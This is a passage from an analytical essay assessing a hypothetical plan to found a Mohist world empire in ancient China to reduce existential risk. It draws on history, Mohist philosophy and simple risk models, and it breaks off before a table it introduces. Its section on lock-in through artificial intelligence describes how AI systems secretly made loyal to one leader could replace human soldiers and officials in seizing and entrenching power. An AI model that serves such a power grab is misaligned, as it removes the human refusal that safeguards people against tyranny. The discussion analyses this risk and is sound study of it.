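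The empire might also have little warning of its collapse. Ciliberti used the number of modern countries inside each empire's borders as a rough measure of its size. Empires that lasted longer than average tended to shrink noticeably in their final years, but those that lasted less than three centuries usually grew to their largest size and stayed there until they collapsed. Officials in such an empire would still control every province shortly before the end, so they would have little reason to start moving the warheads somewhere safe.

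### Whether people would accept a world state

Alexander Wendt, the theorist who expects a world state within about 200 years, thinks such a state could be stable because it would give people recognition, which they want as much as safety. As Jebari and Adler explain his argument, people and groups struggle to have others treat them as having rights and a legitimate standing, and to have others accept what is particular about them. They sometimes give up security to get this recognition.

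Wendt thinks unequal recognition doesn't last. Those denied it will keep struggling for it, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. Those at the top are dissatisfied too, because respect from people they consider inferior means less to them than respect from equals. Only mutual recognition is fully stable, but states that recognise each other could later stop. Wendt concludes that people will want a right to recognition, which only a world state can enforce, because only it can prevent anyone from opting out.

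Wendt's argument supports a world state that grows out of mutual respect, but not one founded by conquest. A Mohist governor in Egypt would rule people without their consent. By Wendt's reasoning, they would resist until they became his equals, so the empire would have to share power with the conquered or pay for permanent garrisons.

Sharing power might still not be enough to hold an empire together. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to nearly all free people in the empire, about as much formal equality as any ancient conqueror granted. Within sixty years the empire had split into three, with breakaway states in Gaul and in the east, where Queen Zenobia ruled from Palmyra. The emperor Aurelian soon reconquered her kingdom, making it one of the shortest-lived states on Ciliberti's list. The leaders of these breakaways were mostly Roman generals and allies who already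 had recognition and wanted power. Wendt's argument may explain why subjects rebel, but ambitious commanders can divide an empire even when its subjects have no grievance.

### How tyrannies have ended

An empire that solved these problems might last too long. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China's government became less repressive after Mao died. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, lists war, resistance and failed successions as the usual causes of such endings.

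Caplan thinks succession decides how long totalitarianism lasts, because a regime survives its founder only if the next leader is equally committed. A totalitarian state that coexists with freer ones must let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall behind, but what they learn weakens their faith in the system. A world government would avoid this dilemma because it would have no outside world to learn about or keep up with. In a 2005 post for Econlib, Caplan therefore called movement towards world government "the great danger" in politics.

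In a chapter that Econlib (2008) quotes, he later estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He put the chance at 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and at 0.1% if it doesn't fall.

Caplan admits that these are guesses, but the gap between 25% and 0.1% would seriously weaken the Mohists' case if it were anywhere near right. Not all of that 25% counts as existential risk, because a regime could last a thousand years and still fall. If one in ten of those regimes never fell, tyranny alone would add 2.5 percentage points to existential risk, half of the five-point reduction used earlier to illustrate the proposer's claim.

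80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower than 5%. It describes Caplan's figure as the chance of "perpetual" totalitarianism, a stronger claim than he made, so the disagreement may be a little smaller than it looks. *Singleton* also doubts that a society under heavy surveillance naturally ends up as a dictatorship. It observes, from what it calls a very informal look at history, that dictatorships aren't very stable and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But it also considers regimes especially likely to get worse just after a violent change, and the empire would begin with the most violent change in history.

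The Soviet case gives some support to these doubts. Stalin's successors ended the mass killings within a few years of his death. Their main reason seems to have been fear of being killed themselves, as many of their colleagues had been under Stalin, rather than comparison with other countries. Officials of a world tyranny would have the same reason to restrain its next leader, since a purge is most dangerous to people near the top.

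*Singleton* suggests looking at isolated societies such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. They took power in 1603 and, from the 1630s, expelled most foreigners and forbade their subjects to travel abroad. The regime fell in 1868, only fifteen years after Americans arrived in warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. It had lasted 265 years, between Arbesman's and Ciliberti's averages for an empire, and outsiders helped bring it down. That fits Caplan's argument fairly well, although Tokugawa rule was far from totalitarian and one isolated country is limited evidence.

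Democracy would be a partial protection at best. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that a world government would make voters' ignorance worse, because voters now learn a good deal about their own government by comparing it with others. People who had known only one government would find it hard to tell whether their poverty was its fault.

### Lock-in through artificial intelligence

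Every past tyranny depended on people who grew old, changed their minds or disobeyed. Technology might remove this dependence and so make lock-in possible, a state in which values or institutions become practically impossible to change. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could become "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. Caplan's list of dangerous technologies includes life extension for dictators, which would postpone succession.

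Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the mental work that people do, would make two new things technically feasible. An institution could preserve a detailed description of its values perfectly, and AI systems could run that institution so that it competently pursued those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

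The argument about preservation rests on how well computers can copy information. Suppose an institution stores its founding values in nine places, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in a given year. Every year, the institution compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority. It loses the original only if at least five copies fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, this happens about once in 80 million years, which makes the method more reliable than any school or priesthood could be at passing on a doctrine.

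The description would also have to apply to situations the founders never imagined. A written law can't do this, but the institution might keep an AI system that judges new cases as the founders would have judged them. Other AI systems could then act as its officials, police and soldiers. They wouldn't die or retire. If one began to behave differently, the institution could replace it with an earlier copy.

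*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a leader could use AI to seize power. Leaders who wanted to do this have always needed the cooperation of many people, and their refusal has been an important safeguard. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops wouldn't attack the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader who had exclusive control of them, or had secretly made them loyal to himself, might need hardly anyone else. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political dangers of this general kind.

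Several problems could keep such a regime from lasting millions of years. Its founders would have to know how to make AI systems hold exactly the values they intended. If they made a mistake, the system might fail, or it might lock in something nobody wanted, which would be no less catastrophic. Nine copies give little protection against an error that all nine share, such as a flaw in the program that compares them. A rebel who learned of that flaw could corrupt them all at once. Bostrom adds that some technologies work against central control, including cryptography, which lets people communicate in secret.

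Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also make a claim about what technology would allow, but rulers might not choose to use it that way. A dictator might hesitate to bind himself to rules he could never change, and a group of rulers might not agree on what to preserve. Officials in the proposer's empire would have a special reason to refuse, because they are supposed to believe in a long reflection before humanity does anything irreversible.

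Competition between states could also end in lock-in if one state won decisive control of advanced AI. The empire would make lock-in easier because it would already have conquered the world. Whoever controlled the government when the technology arrived would only have to keep control. But the empire might not last that long. AI that could run a government would presumably arrive some decades after nuclear weapons. If the gap were 80 years, the empire would have to survive for 265 years in all, and the chance of that is about 30% based on Arbesman's average.

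### Emergency powers without an end

The empire's rulers would have an unusually good excuse for holding on to power, because they would believe, and teach everyone else, that humanity might destroy itself if it made a mistake. A government can justify almost anything as a defence against the end of the world, including the surveillance that might protect people from easily made weapons.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the study of existential risk on similar grounds in *Democratising Risk*. They use the term "response risk" for the danger that people trying to prevent a catastrophe will recommend something harmful. They object in particular to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which defines existential risk by the loss of an enormous and technologically advanced future. Under this definition, a world where people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major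 technological progress could count as a catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. They think few people would accept that. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and warn that giving a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of the species is "highly risky".

Cremer and Kemp are writing about researchers who advise governments, but the danger would be much greater under the Mohist plan, because the traveller would give weapons and a theory of humanity's long-term interests to one small group and help it conquer everyone else. If the theory were wrong in some important way, nobody outside the group would have the power to say so. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular theory can be right, but they argue that when we don't know which theory is right, we should let a wider range of people decide which risks to take.

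In some emergencies, a vote would take too long. The Roman republic dealt with these by appointing a dictator, who held supreme power for at most six months. This worked for about three hundred years, largely because the emergencies were wars that ended and because the dictators stepped down. In 82 BC Sulla took the office without a time limit, and in 44 BC Caesar became dictator for life.

A six-month limit makes little sense for existential risk. The danger from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases lasts for as long as people know how to make them, so the emergency has no obvious end. Even officials who sincerely wanted to protect humanity would have trouble deciding when to give up their powers, and others could cite the continuing danger to keep theirs indefinitely.

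### Making the state last and the rulers replaceable

Many of the things that would hold the empire together would also protect a tyrant. Loyal garrisons, fast communications, informers in every village and an orderly succession would all make the empire less likely to break up, whoever ruled it.

A simple calculation shows when it would be better for the empire to last longer. Suppose each break-up in a dangerous century has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that the empire has some chance of becoming a tyranny, that a tyranny ends only when the empire does, and that a tyranny lasting a thousand years is effectively permanent.

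| Average lifespan of the empire | Risk from break-up | Risk from tyranny, if 10% of empires become tyrannies | Risk from tyranny, if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 years | 3.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2,200 years | 0.4% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 22,000 years | 0.05% | 9.6% | 1.0% |

If one empire in a hundred becomes a tyranny, making the empire more durable lowers the total risk from about 3.7% to about 1%. If one in ten does, the same durability raises the total risk from about 3.8% to 9.6%, and the world is better off with an empire that falls apart after a couple of centuries. The proposer wanted the Mohists to have a theory of organisation for holding a large empire together, but such a theory is valuable only if the empire is very unlikely to become a tyranny.

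People can often get rid of a tyrant without breaking up the state, but the calculation assumes they can't. The United States has kept the same constitution since 1789 and has replaced its president dozens of times, although it also fought a civil war that killed around 700,000 people. If the empire could remove its rulers regularly and peacefully, it could last for a very long time without any particular government staying in power.

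Little of what the traveller brings would help the empire last. The critic had complained that the plan didn't include democracy, and the Mohists' own leaders chose their successors, which allows a bad leader to choose a worse one. The traveller could add a constitution with fixed terms of office, courts that can overrule the emperor, and separate commands for the army and the most dangerous weapons. But fixed terms matter only if the soldiers will obey the new ruler when the old one refuses to leave. A general who sided with the old ruler would have to worry only about the other generals, because there would be no foreign governments to react.

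## What a consequentialist culture would change

The proposer relied less on constitutions than on officials who would care about the far future, heed ancient warnings and put safety first. These officials would get most of their ideas from the traveller, but the Mohists already had their own doctrine, which would support some of those ideas and hinder others.

### What the Mohists taught

The Mohists considered a practice right if it benefited everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*, they counted material wealth, a large population and social order as benefits, but not individual happiness. Social order included peace, shared moral standards, kind fathers, loyal subjects and neighbours who helped each other. Most scholars read this as an early form of utilitarianism, though *Is Mohism Really Li-Promotionalism?* questions that reading. Others think that for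 the Mohists an action was right because Heaven, a sky god who cares about everyone equally, wanted it. Either way, they defended almost all their proposals by pointing to good effects, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu)*.

The Mohists' best-known principle was inclusive care, which meant caring about other people's families and states as much as one's own. Their examples of it are fairly modest, such as not robbing or attacking each other, doing one's duty to relatives, and helping those who have no family. Later Mohists explained that we should care equally about everyone but do more for those close to us.

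The Mohists hated luxury because of what it cost the poor. *Mohists*, an essay on the philosopher Chris Fraser's book about the school, notes that one set of ceremonial bells could cost many times what a peasant earned in a lifetime. The Mohists wanted to end lavish funerals and court concerts, and some even objected to tasty food. One passage suggests requiring men to marry at twenty and women at fifteen so that the population would grow.

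Frugality could make the empire safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society begins to give up consumption for safety once extra consumption has lost most of its value. Officials who saw little value in anything beyond food, clothing and shelter would reach that point while the empire was still fairly poor. But their desire for a large population could delay that point by keeping most of their subjects near subsistence.

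### A doctrine against conquest

To found their empire, the Mohists would have to wage aggressive war, the thing they condemned most. In the *Mozi*, the book of the school's writings, they criticize gentlemen who accept that murdering ten people is ten times as wrong as murdering one, yet applaud attacks on whole states (translation on the Chinese Text Project). According to Fraser's *The Mozi and Just War Theory in Pre-Han Thought*, the school held that defence was justified when unavoidable, war to punish a great crime very rarely, and aggression never.

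The Mohists weren't pacifists. They trained militias, wrote manuals on resisting sieges, and wanted states to keep strong defences. In one story, Mozi walks for ten days and nights to stop the king of Chu from attacking the smaller state of Song. He repels nine mock assaults by the king's engineer, using his belt as the city wall, and says that 300 of his followers are already waiting in Song with his equipment. The king calls off the attack.

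In *Condemnation of Offensive War III* (Chinese Text Project), Mozi argues that the success of a few large states that grew through war does not justify conquest. More than ten thousand states once existed, he says, and only four remain, so praising conquest for its winners is like praising a doctor who treats ten thousand patients and cures four.

The same chapter contains a possible excuse for the empire. Mozi says the ancient sage-kings who overthrew tyrants were punishing them, not attacking them, and that Heaven had shown its approval through signs such as a rain of blood and dragons in a temple. A ruler who wanted a war could easily invent such signs. Qin found a simpler excuse in the idea of "righteous arms", which was praised in a book that scholars working for its chief minister completed in 239 BC. The book rejected the Mohists' preference for defence, and the victorious empire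 later used the theme of righteous arms in its propaganda.

The Mohists could also try to unite the world by protecting it. Mozi imagines a ruler who rescues small states from attack, repairs their walls and shares his grain with them, until the whole world willingly submits to him. With the traveller's weapons, the Mohists could protect any threatened state that agreed to join them. This would fit their doctrine much better than conquest, and members would have less reason to rebel. But a member could leave once the danger had passed, and rivals might copy the weapons before the league grew large.

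The traveller's philosophy provides a more direct argument for conquest. A war as deadly as the Mongols' would kill between 7.5 and 22.5 million people, which a Mohist who counted only living people would find very hard to defend. But to a Mohist who also counted a trillion expected future people, even 22.5 million deaths would seem worthwhile if the war lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.00225 percentage points. Nobody could tell whether a war had an effect that small, or even whether it made extinction more or less likely. The traveller would be giving the Mohists an argument for breaking their firmest rule, and every later emperor could use it too.

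### Whether officials would report mistakes

The Mohists believed that before governments existed, people fought because each had a different idea of what was right. They wanted a ruler to unify everyone's moral judgements. In the Chinese Text Project's *Identification with the Superior I*, the ruler orders people to report anything good or bad to their superiors, and to think right whatever their superiors think right. They must also advise a superior who is at fault, and must not band together with others of low rank. The ruler punishes those who disobey. In another Chinese Text Project passage, failing to report a wrongdoer counts as doing the wrong oneself.

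These rules would produce many reports about ordinary people. They would work less well for an engineer who thinks his superior has approved an unsafe reactor. He has a duty to object, but also a duty to agree with his superior about what is right, and the superior decides whether the objection is good advice or disobedience. If he first asks other engineers whether they agree, he may be guilty of banding together.

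In 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao about the problems of the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated the letter, accused Peng of leading a clique against the party, and dismissed him. Officials who might have reported the famine saw what had happened to him, and the government continued policies that were starving people.

Each level of government adds another official who can withhold bad news. In the Mohist system, a villager's report passes through the head of the village, the head of the district and the lord of the state before it reaches the emperor. If each passes on unwelcome news 80% of the time, about 51% of it reaches him (0.8³). With eight levels, about 17% would. A second, independent chain of three officials would raise the share from 51% to 76%, but officials afraid of forming a faction would be unlikely to create a second chain.

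The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the Mohists against the charge that they wanted blind obedience. The duty to criticise superiors requires people to judge for themselves. The Mohists also thought that a corrupt ruler would lose his subjects' cooperation and his government would then collapse, so even a selfish ruler had a reason to govern well. The fear of losing cooperation might restrain a ruler whose policies caused visible hardship for years, but it wouldn't help with a dangerous laboratory, because nobody would withdraw their cooperation until after the accident.

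A duty to criticise can survive for a long time in an empire, though the critics suffer greatly for it. In 1566 the Chinese official Hai Rui bought himself a coffin before sending the emperor a memorial that attacked his conduct. He was imprisoned and released only after the emperor died. The traveller could ask the Mohists to set up an office that received technical warnings separately and protected whoever sent them. They would have to accept that disagreement about facts isn't disorder, which would change their doctrine considerably.

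### Caring about the far future

Longtermism would lower risk by persuading officials to fund protection against disasters that would happen after their deaths. Officials who didn't discount the future at all would give a disaster a century away about seven times as much weight as the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation does.

The Mohists were probably better prepared for this idea than most ancient schools. A fragment in one of the later chapters of the *Mozi* treats care for past and future generations as equal to care for people alive now. But the later Mohists also thought we should do more for those close to us, so they could care equally about people in the distant future and still do almost nothing for them.

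The Mohists' arguments for inclusive care also depended heavily on people returning favours. They said a good son should help other people's parents so that others will help his. People born in a thousand years can't help anyone's parents now, so the traveller would have to give the Mohists a different reason to care about the future. That reason would also have to persuade emperors who reigned for about 14 years on average and whose subjects could rebel if they went hungry.

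For most of the time before nuclear weapons, even an emperor persuaded of longtermism could do little for the far future beyond keeping the government stable and the texts legible. The value of longtermism to the empire therefore depends mainly on whether the last few generations of officials before nuclear weapons still believed in it.

### Warnings meant to last for centuries

The traveller's texts would let people recognise a danger before it harmed them. Japan has tried to pass on warnings by putting up hundreds of stones along its coast to commemorate tsunamis and advise people how to survive the next one. Some are more than 600 years old.

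A tsunami in 1896 left only two survivors in the village of Aneyoshi. People resettled there, and another tsunami in 1933 left four. The villagers then moved uphill and set up a stone inscribed with a warning not to build homes below it. In 2011 one of the largest tsunamis in Japan's history stopped about 100 metres short of the stone, and the houses above it were unharmed.

Many other places had stones, but people had built below them or stopped paying attention to them, partly because they trusted modern sea walls. The tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing in Japan. The Aneyoshi stone had advantages over the traveller's texts because it was less than eighty years old, it stood exactly where it applied, and anyone could tell whether a house was above or below it.

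Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied how long people remember floods, using records of 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in what is now the Czech Republic. For about a generation after each of seven extreme floods, people founded new settlements in safer places, but the next generation moved back towards the river. Fanta and his colleagues concluded that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. The Mohists' descendants would have no witnesses, because the disasters in their texts would never have happened.

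Reverence could keep the texts in use much longer than a stone. People have recited the story of Noah's flood for well over two thousand years. But a revered story is hard to apply to a new situation. A Mohist scholar who had read about intelligent golems might ban a harmless mechanical doll and fail to recognise a dangerous computer program because the program had no body. A more specific warning is easier to act on but more likely to describe the wrong thing.

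Religion might also make people complacent. The Mohists believed that Heaven wanted people to live, and their descendants might conclude that Heaven would never let humanity die out. But the Mohists argued strongly against belief in fate, because they thought people who believe everything is destined stop trying. Someone who has learned this from childhood may be less likely to think a prophesied end of the world is inevitable, and more likely to try to prevent it.

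### Reflection and disagreement

Careful reflection would help most before an irreversible step, such as a test with a small chance of igniting the atmosphere. The Mohists had three explicit standards for judging a claim: whether it agreed with what the ancient sage-kings had done, whether it fitted what people had seen and heard, and whether it would benefit the state and its people if the government acted on it.

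No sage-king had any experience of nuclear weapons, so precedent would be of little use. The test of benefit could do harm by justifying false beliefs that seem useful. The Mohists argued for the existence of ghosts partly on the grounds that people who fear punishment by ghosts commit fewer crimes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that much of this argument would work equally well if there were no ghosts. An official who reasoned the same way could keep people calm by teaching that the empire's reactors were safe, whether or not they were, and after a few generations his successors might believe it themselves.

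Reflection also needs people who disagree. The Mohists were good at argument and expected a reasonable person to give way to whoever had the better reasons. But they apparently regarded even moderate differences over right and wrong as a kind of disorder. The "long reflection" that the traveller would teach them could require people to spend centuries exploring incompatible ideas about what is valuable. A government whose purpose was to unify moral judgements might declare the reflection finished as soon as it had an answer it liked.

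### Paying for prevention and accepting delay

The Mohists already wanted governments to spend less on pleasure and more on preparing for disaster. In one dialogue, Mozi scolds a minister for spending money on luxuries instead of soldiers. A late chapter lists weak city walls among the worst problems a state can have, and says that a state without three years' food in store is hardly a state. A culture with these priorities could easily have come to fund vaccines and shelters too.

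Each of the proposer's "percentage points" of the economy would be more than a trillion dollars a year at today's world output. By contrast, Ord noted in *The Precipice* that the international body supporting the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

Successful prevention looks like waste. The Mohists judged every custom by whether it made people richer, more numerous or more orderly, and an unused shelter does none of these. An office that guarded against golems for a thousand years before anyone could build one would also attract people who wanted a quiet job. If the office still had money when the danger arrived, the army could argue that a larger arsenal was the best protection.

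Officials might be willing to delay an invention useful only as a weapon, but many dangerous inventions have other uses. In the early twentieth century, German chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Factories used it to make both explosives and the fertiliser that now helps to feed billions of people. Mohists who wanted a large, well-fed population would find it very hard to postpone such a discovery.

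Delay is also possible without a consequentialist empire. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for resuming most of the work. This happened during the Cold War, although the pause was short and the experiments had little commercial or military value yet.

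### Rulers who calculate

The first respondent's worry, that the government would say the ends justify the means, applies more to some consequentialists than to others. Someone who judges each action separately may kill an innocent person whenever doing so seems to produce a better overall outcome. The Mohists usually judged general practices, such as a funeral custom or a way of governing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "practice consequentialism". They could forbid officials to kill innocent people on the grounds that a government with this rule does better than one without it.

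In some stories, Mohists kept such rules even when it meant losing a son or their own lives. One leader, Fu Tun, lived in Qin, where his son killed a man. The king pardoned the son because Fu Tun was old and had no other children. Fu Tun had him executed anyway, saying that Mohist law punished murder with death to deter killing. Another leader, Meng Sheng, had promised to guard a town for its lord in 381 BC. When a force too strong to resist came to take it, a follower objected that dying there would do the lord no good and might wipe out the Mohists. Meng Sheng answered that if they broke their promise, nobody would ever trust a Mohist again. He and about 180 followers died there.

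Meng Sheng's reasoning is consequentialist, since he kept the promise for the sake of what people would later think of Mohists. It is also risky, because the follower could have been right. Still, leaders who reasoned like this might keep their treaties and leave office when their terms ended. But a ruler can always claim that the present case is too important for the usual rule. Existential risk makes this claim easy to make, and the Mohists would already have used it to set aside their rule against aggressive war when they founded the empire.

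A ruler who tries to maximise expected value may also accept enormous gambles. Suppose he can take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. The expected value is 1.02 times what he has now, so he accepts, and he would accept again for the same reason. After ten such bets, the world has a 0.12% chance of still existing. In a world of many states, a ruler can sometimes risk only his own country on such a bet, but the Mohist emperor would have to risk the whole world.

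A consequentialist doesn't have to accept the bet. If doubling people's wealth makes their lives much less than twice as good, the bet has a negative expected value. The Mohists' short list of goods would favour refusing it, because people who already have enough to eat and live in peace have little left to gain. However, the list also included a larger population, and the traveller's books would describe a future with trillions of people. An emperor who valued each additional life equally could still find the bet attractive.

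The most serious objection is that the calculations could be wrong. *Mohists* argues that consequentialism depends more than any other ethical system on "actually being right", citing the supposed signs from Heaven as an example. A ruler who waited for these signs might fail to stop an atrocity, or might start a war because someone had faked them. The traveller could tell the Mohists that there were no such signs, but the officials would make other mistakes.

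Choosing the policy with the best estimate makes these mistakes worse. Suppose officials compare ten policies, none of which has any effect on existential risk, and their estimates are typically off by one percentage point in either direction. The policy that looks best will appear, on average, to lower the risk by about 1.5 points. Careful officials could correct for this, for consequentialist reasons, by having a separate group repeat the estimate for the chosen policy and by distrusting large effects that rest on weak evidence.

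Rulers with other moral views also start wars and make confident mistakes. Qin's officials were far more ruthless than the Mohists, and many twentieth-century leaders took great risks for national honour. So these objections don't show that consequentialists would govern worse than actual rulers have. They do suggest that a consequentialist empire would need the same protections as any other government, and that its officials would have unusually good arguments for making exceptions to them.

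### Whether the doctrine would last

Mohism was among the most influential schools in China in the fourth and third centuries BC, but it disappeared within about a century of unification. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* puts its end around the middle of the Western Han dynasty, which began in 206 BC. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia*, the organised communities probably didn't survive into the Qin dynasty.

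Once China was united, no small states were left to hire experts in defence. Confucians adopted some of the Mohists' most attractive ideas, such as concern for everyone's welfare. The Mohists' remaining distinctive views were mostly a dislike of music, ritual and comfort, which had little appeal for people who could afford them. According to a listener's notes on *Rationally Speaking #223 (16 Dec 2018)*, an interview with Fraser, some members gained status by giving away their possessions, until it seemed impossible to be a proper Mohist and live comfortably. This may have made the school even less inviting. The *Mozi* nearly vanished, but survived because someone had copied it into a huge collection of Daoist scripture.

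If the Mohists ruled the empire, they wouldn't need anyone to hire them, and they could require officials to study their texts. But those officials would soon be rich, and their children would want concerts and comfortable houses. The doctrine would have to become less austere to keep their support. Early sources mention six Mohist groups that quarrelled over doctrine within about two centuries of the founder's death. Such quarrels would be more dangerous in a state whose authority depended on everyone sharing the same morality. After Christianity became the official religion of the Roman Empire, a dispute over the nature of Christ divided Constantinople from much of Egypt and Syria, and emperors tried for almost two centuries to settle it without success.

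In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the Mohists' period to show how values can become locked in. During this period, known as the Hundred Schools of Thought, Confucians, Mohists, Daoists and Legalists competed for influence. MacAskill compares such periods to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. Qin tried to impose Legalism, a philosophy of strict laws and state power, but its dynasty collapsed after 15 years. The Han dynasty later favoured Confucianism, which remained dominant for most of the next two thousand years.

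This supports the proposer's choice of date, since a traveller arriving around 400 BC might be able to change which doctrine won. But MacAskill draws nearly the opposite lesson from the story. He thinks our own values are probably mistaken in ways we can't see, so we should keep the world open to moral change. The Mohists had no place for individual liberty and very little for beauty. If they had won as completely as the Confucians did, later generations might have found those mistakes hard to correct.

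Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, is the closest historical parallel to the emperor the proposer had in mind, and the proposer suggested him as an alternative to the Mohists. After a war in Kalinga that, by his own account, killed 100,000 people, he publicly regretted the slaughter and turned to Buddhism. He had moral teachings carved on rocks and pillars across his empire and appointed officials to promote them, though he didn't give Kalinga its independence. His dynasty fell about fifty years after his death, when a general murdered the last emperor. Buddhism flourished elsewhere in Asia but had nearly disappeared from most of India by the end of the Middle Ages. When a sultan of Delhi had two of the pillars moved to his capital in the fourteenth century, nobody could read the inscriptions, and scholars didn't decipher the script until the 1830s.

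Each new emperor could change the official doctrine. If a new emperor took over every 14 years and had a 5% chance of permanently abandoning the traveller's ideas, the ideas would have about a 51% chance of lasting 185 years, the time from the industrial revolution to nuclear weapons, but only a 0.02% chance of lasting from 400 BC to 1945. With a 1% chance at each succession, these figures would be about 88% and 19%. They don't include the risk that the empire itself would collapse.

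Confucianism outlasted many dynasties, but emperors could honour it without following it. When a Han crown prince urged his father, Emperor Xuan, to rely more on Confucian scholars, the emperor replied that the dynasty had always combined their ideals with the methods of conquerors. Confucianism lasted partly because studying it became a way to gain office. From the early fourteenth century until 1905, candidates for most high offices had to pass examinations based on one approved interpretation of its classics. The Mohists could examine their officials on the traveller's warnings in the same way. But such examinations reward people for repeating accepted interpretations, so they might preserve the warnings without teaching anyone to recognise a danger that the traveller had described badly.

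## Whether a lower risk would be worth two thousand years

The critic conceded after the proposer argued that lowering existential risk by even one percentage point was worth two thousand years of poor human life. Neither of them estimated the value of the lost centuries or of the future.

### What the plan would give up

If the traveller brought technology forward by two thousand years, people would still live through those years, but with the technology of a later age. The long, poor period between the Warring States and the industrial revolution would never happen. If humanity also ended two thousand years sooner, no extra years with advanced technology would replace that period.

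The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* lists about 42.5 billion births between AD 1 and 1750. Its assumptions imply nearly 9 billion more in the four centuries before that, for a total of about 51 billion. The figures in Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) imply only about 29 billion for the same period. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different life expectancies. The Bureau assumes 60 to 80 births a year for every thousand people, which would mean most people died very young. Random Lives found no documented population whose lives stayed that short for long, and assumes a life expectancy of about 24 years and 42 births a year per thousand.

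The world's loss is better measured in years of life than in births, because perhaps half of all children died before they were five. Counting years also avoids the dispute over birth rates. One series of estimates collected by the U.S. Census Bureau rises from 162 million people in 400 BC to 770 million in 1750. That adds up to about 650 billion years of life. At today's population of 8.3 billion, people live that many years in about eight decades.

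If every year of life counts equally, the twenty-odd lost centuries are worth only about 0.8 of a century at today's population. If hunger, illness and grief made a year of life then half as good as a year now, the lost centuries are worth about 0.4 of a century. The half is a guess, and someone who thinks peasants enjoyed life about as much as we do would use 0.8.

### The value of the future

When the lost centuries are gone for good, the trade is worth making if

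fall in risk × value of the future > value of the lost centuries.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model of the value of the future that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r, and nothing after a catastrophe has any value. Humanity gets the value of the first century with probability 1 − r, the value of the second with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The sum is

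value of the future = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and about a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%. Cumulative risk is 100% in both cases, so the "fall in risk" in the trade has to mean a better chance of getting through the dangerous period, after which humanity faces the later risk r.

If the later risk is 20% a century, humanity would last four more centuries on average, so a gain of one percentage point in the chance of survival is worth 0.01 × 4 centuries, or four years. For that gain to make up for twenty centuries as valuable as ours, the later risk would have to be below about 0.05% a century. Humanity would then last about 200,000 more years on average, roughly as long as our species has existed.

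The next table shows the highest later risk per century at which the trade still pays.

| How the lost centuries count | Their value in present centuries | Gain of one point | Gain of five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each equal to a present century | 20 | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| By years lived | 0.8 | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| By years lived, each half as good | 0.4 | 2.4% | 11% |

Counting years lived instead of centuries makes the trade much easier to justify. But every figure in the table is still below Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century. If the danger stayed at that level forever, even a gain of five points wouldn't be worth the loss.

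Future centuries might be more valuable than ours, with more people living better lives. Thorstad considers a case in which a century's value grows in proportion to its number, so the tenth century from now is worth ten of ours. At a constant risk of 20%, the future is then worth 20 present centuries, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 0.2, still less than the smallest estimate of the loss. If the tenth century is instead worth a hundred of ours, a one-point reduction is worth 1.8 centuries, which is enough to outweigh the loss unless we count the lost centuries as equal to our own.

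The empire might also lower the risk for longer than a single dangerous period. A commenter on *Summary*, the digest of a later version of Thorstad's paper, calculates that permanently halving a 20% risk would raise the value of the future from four centuries to nine. Those five extra centuries would more than make up for 0.8 of a century, but not for twenty. But an empire is unlikely to have a permanent effect. If it removed all risk for N centuries, then collapsed and the old risk returned, the gain in the model would be only N centuries. An empire with Arbesman's average lifespan would therefore add about two. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the same model to let the persistence of a reduction vary.

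### The time of perils

So if we count years lived, a long-lasting and very effective empire could make up for the loss even in a world that stayed dangerous. The proposer's much bolder argument relied on a future lasting billions of years with vastly more people in it, which is possible only if the risk falls almost to zero. Even a risk of one in 10,000 a year leaves about a 10⁻⁴³ chance of surviving a million years, according to a comment in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*

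The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives a few centuries. Thorstad adds it to his model by assuming the risk is 20% a century for N centuries and much lower afterwards. The table gives his results, in present centuries, for an action that lowers the risk in the first century from 20% to 18%.

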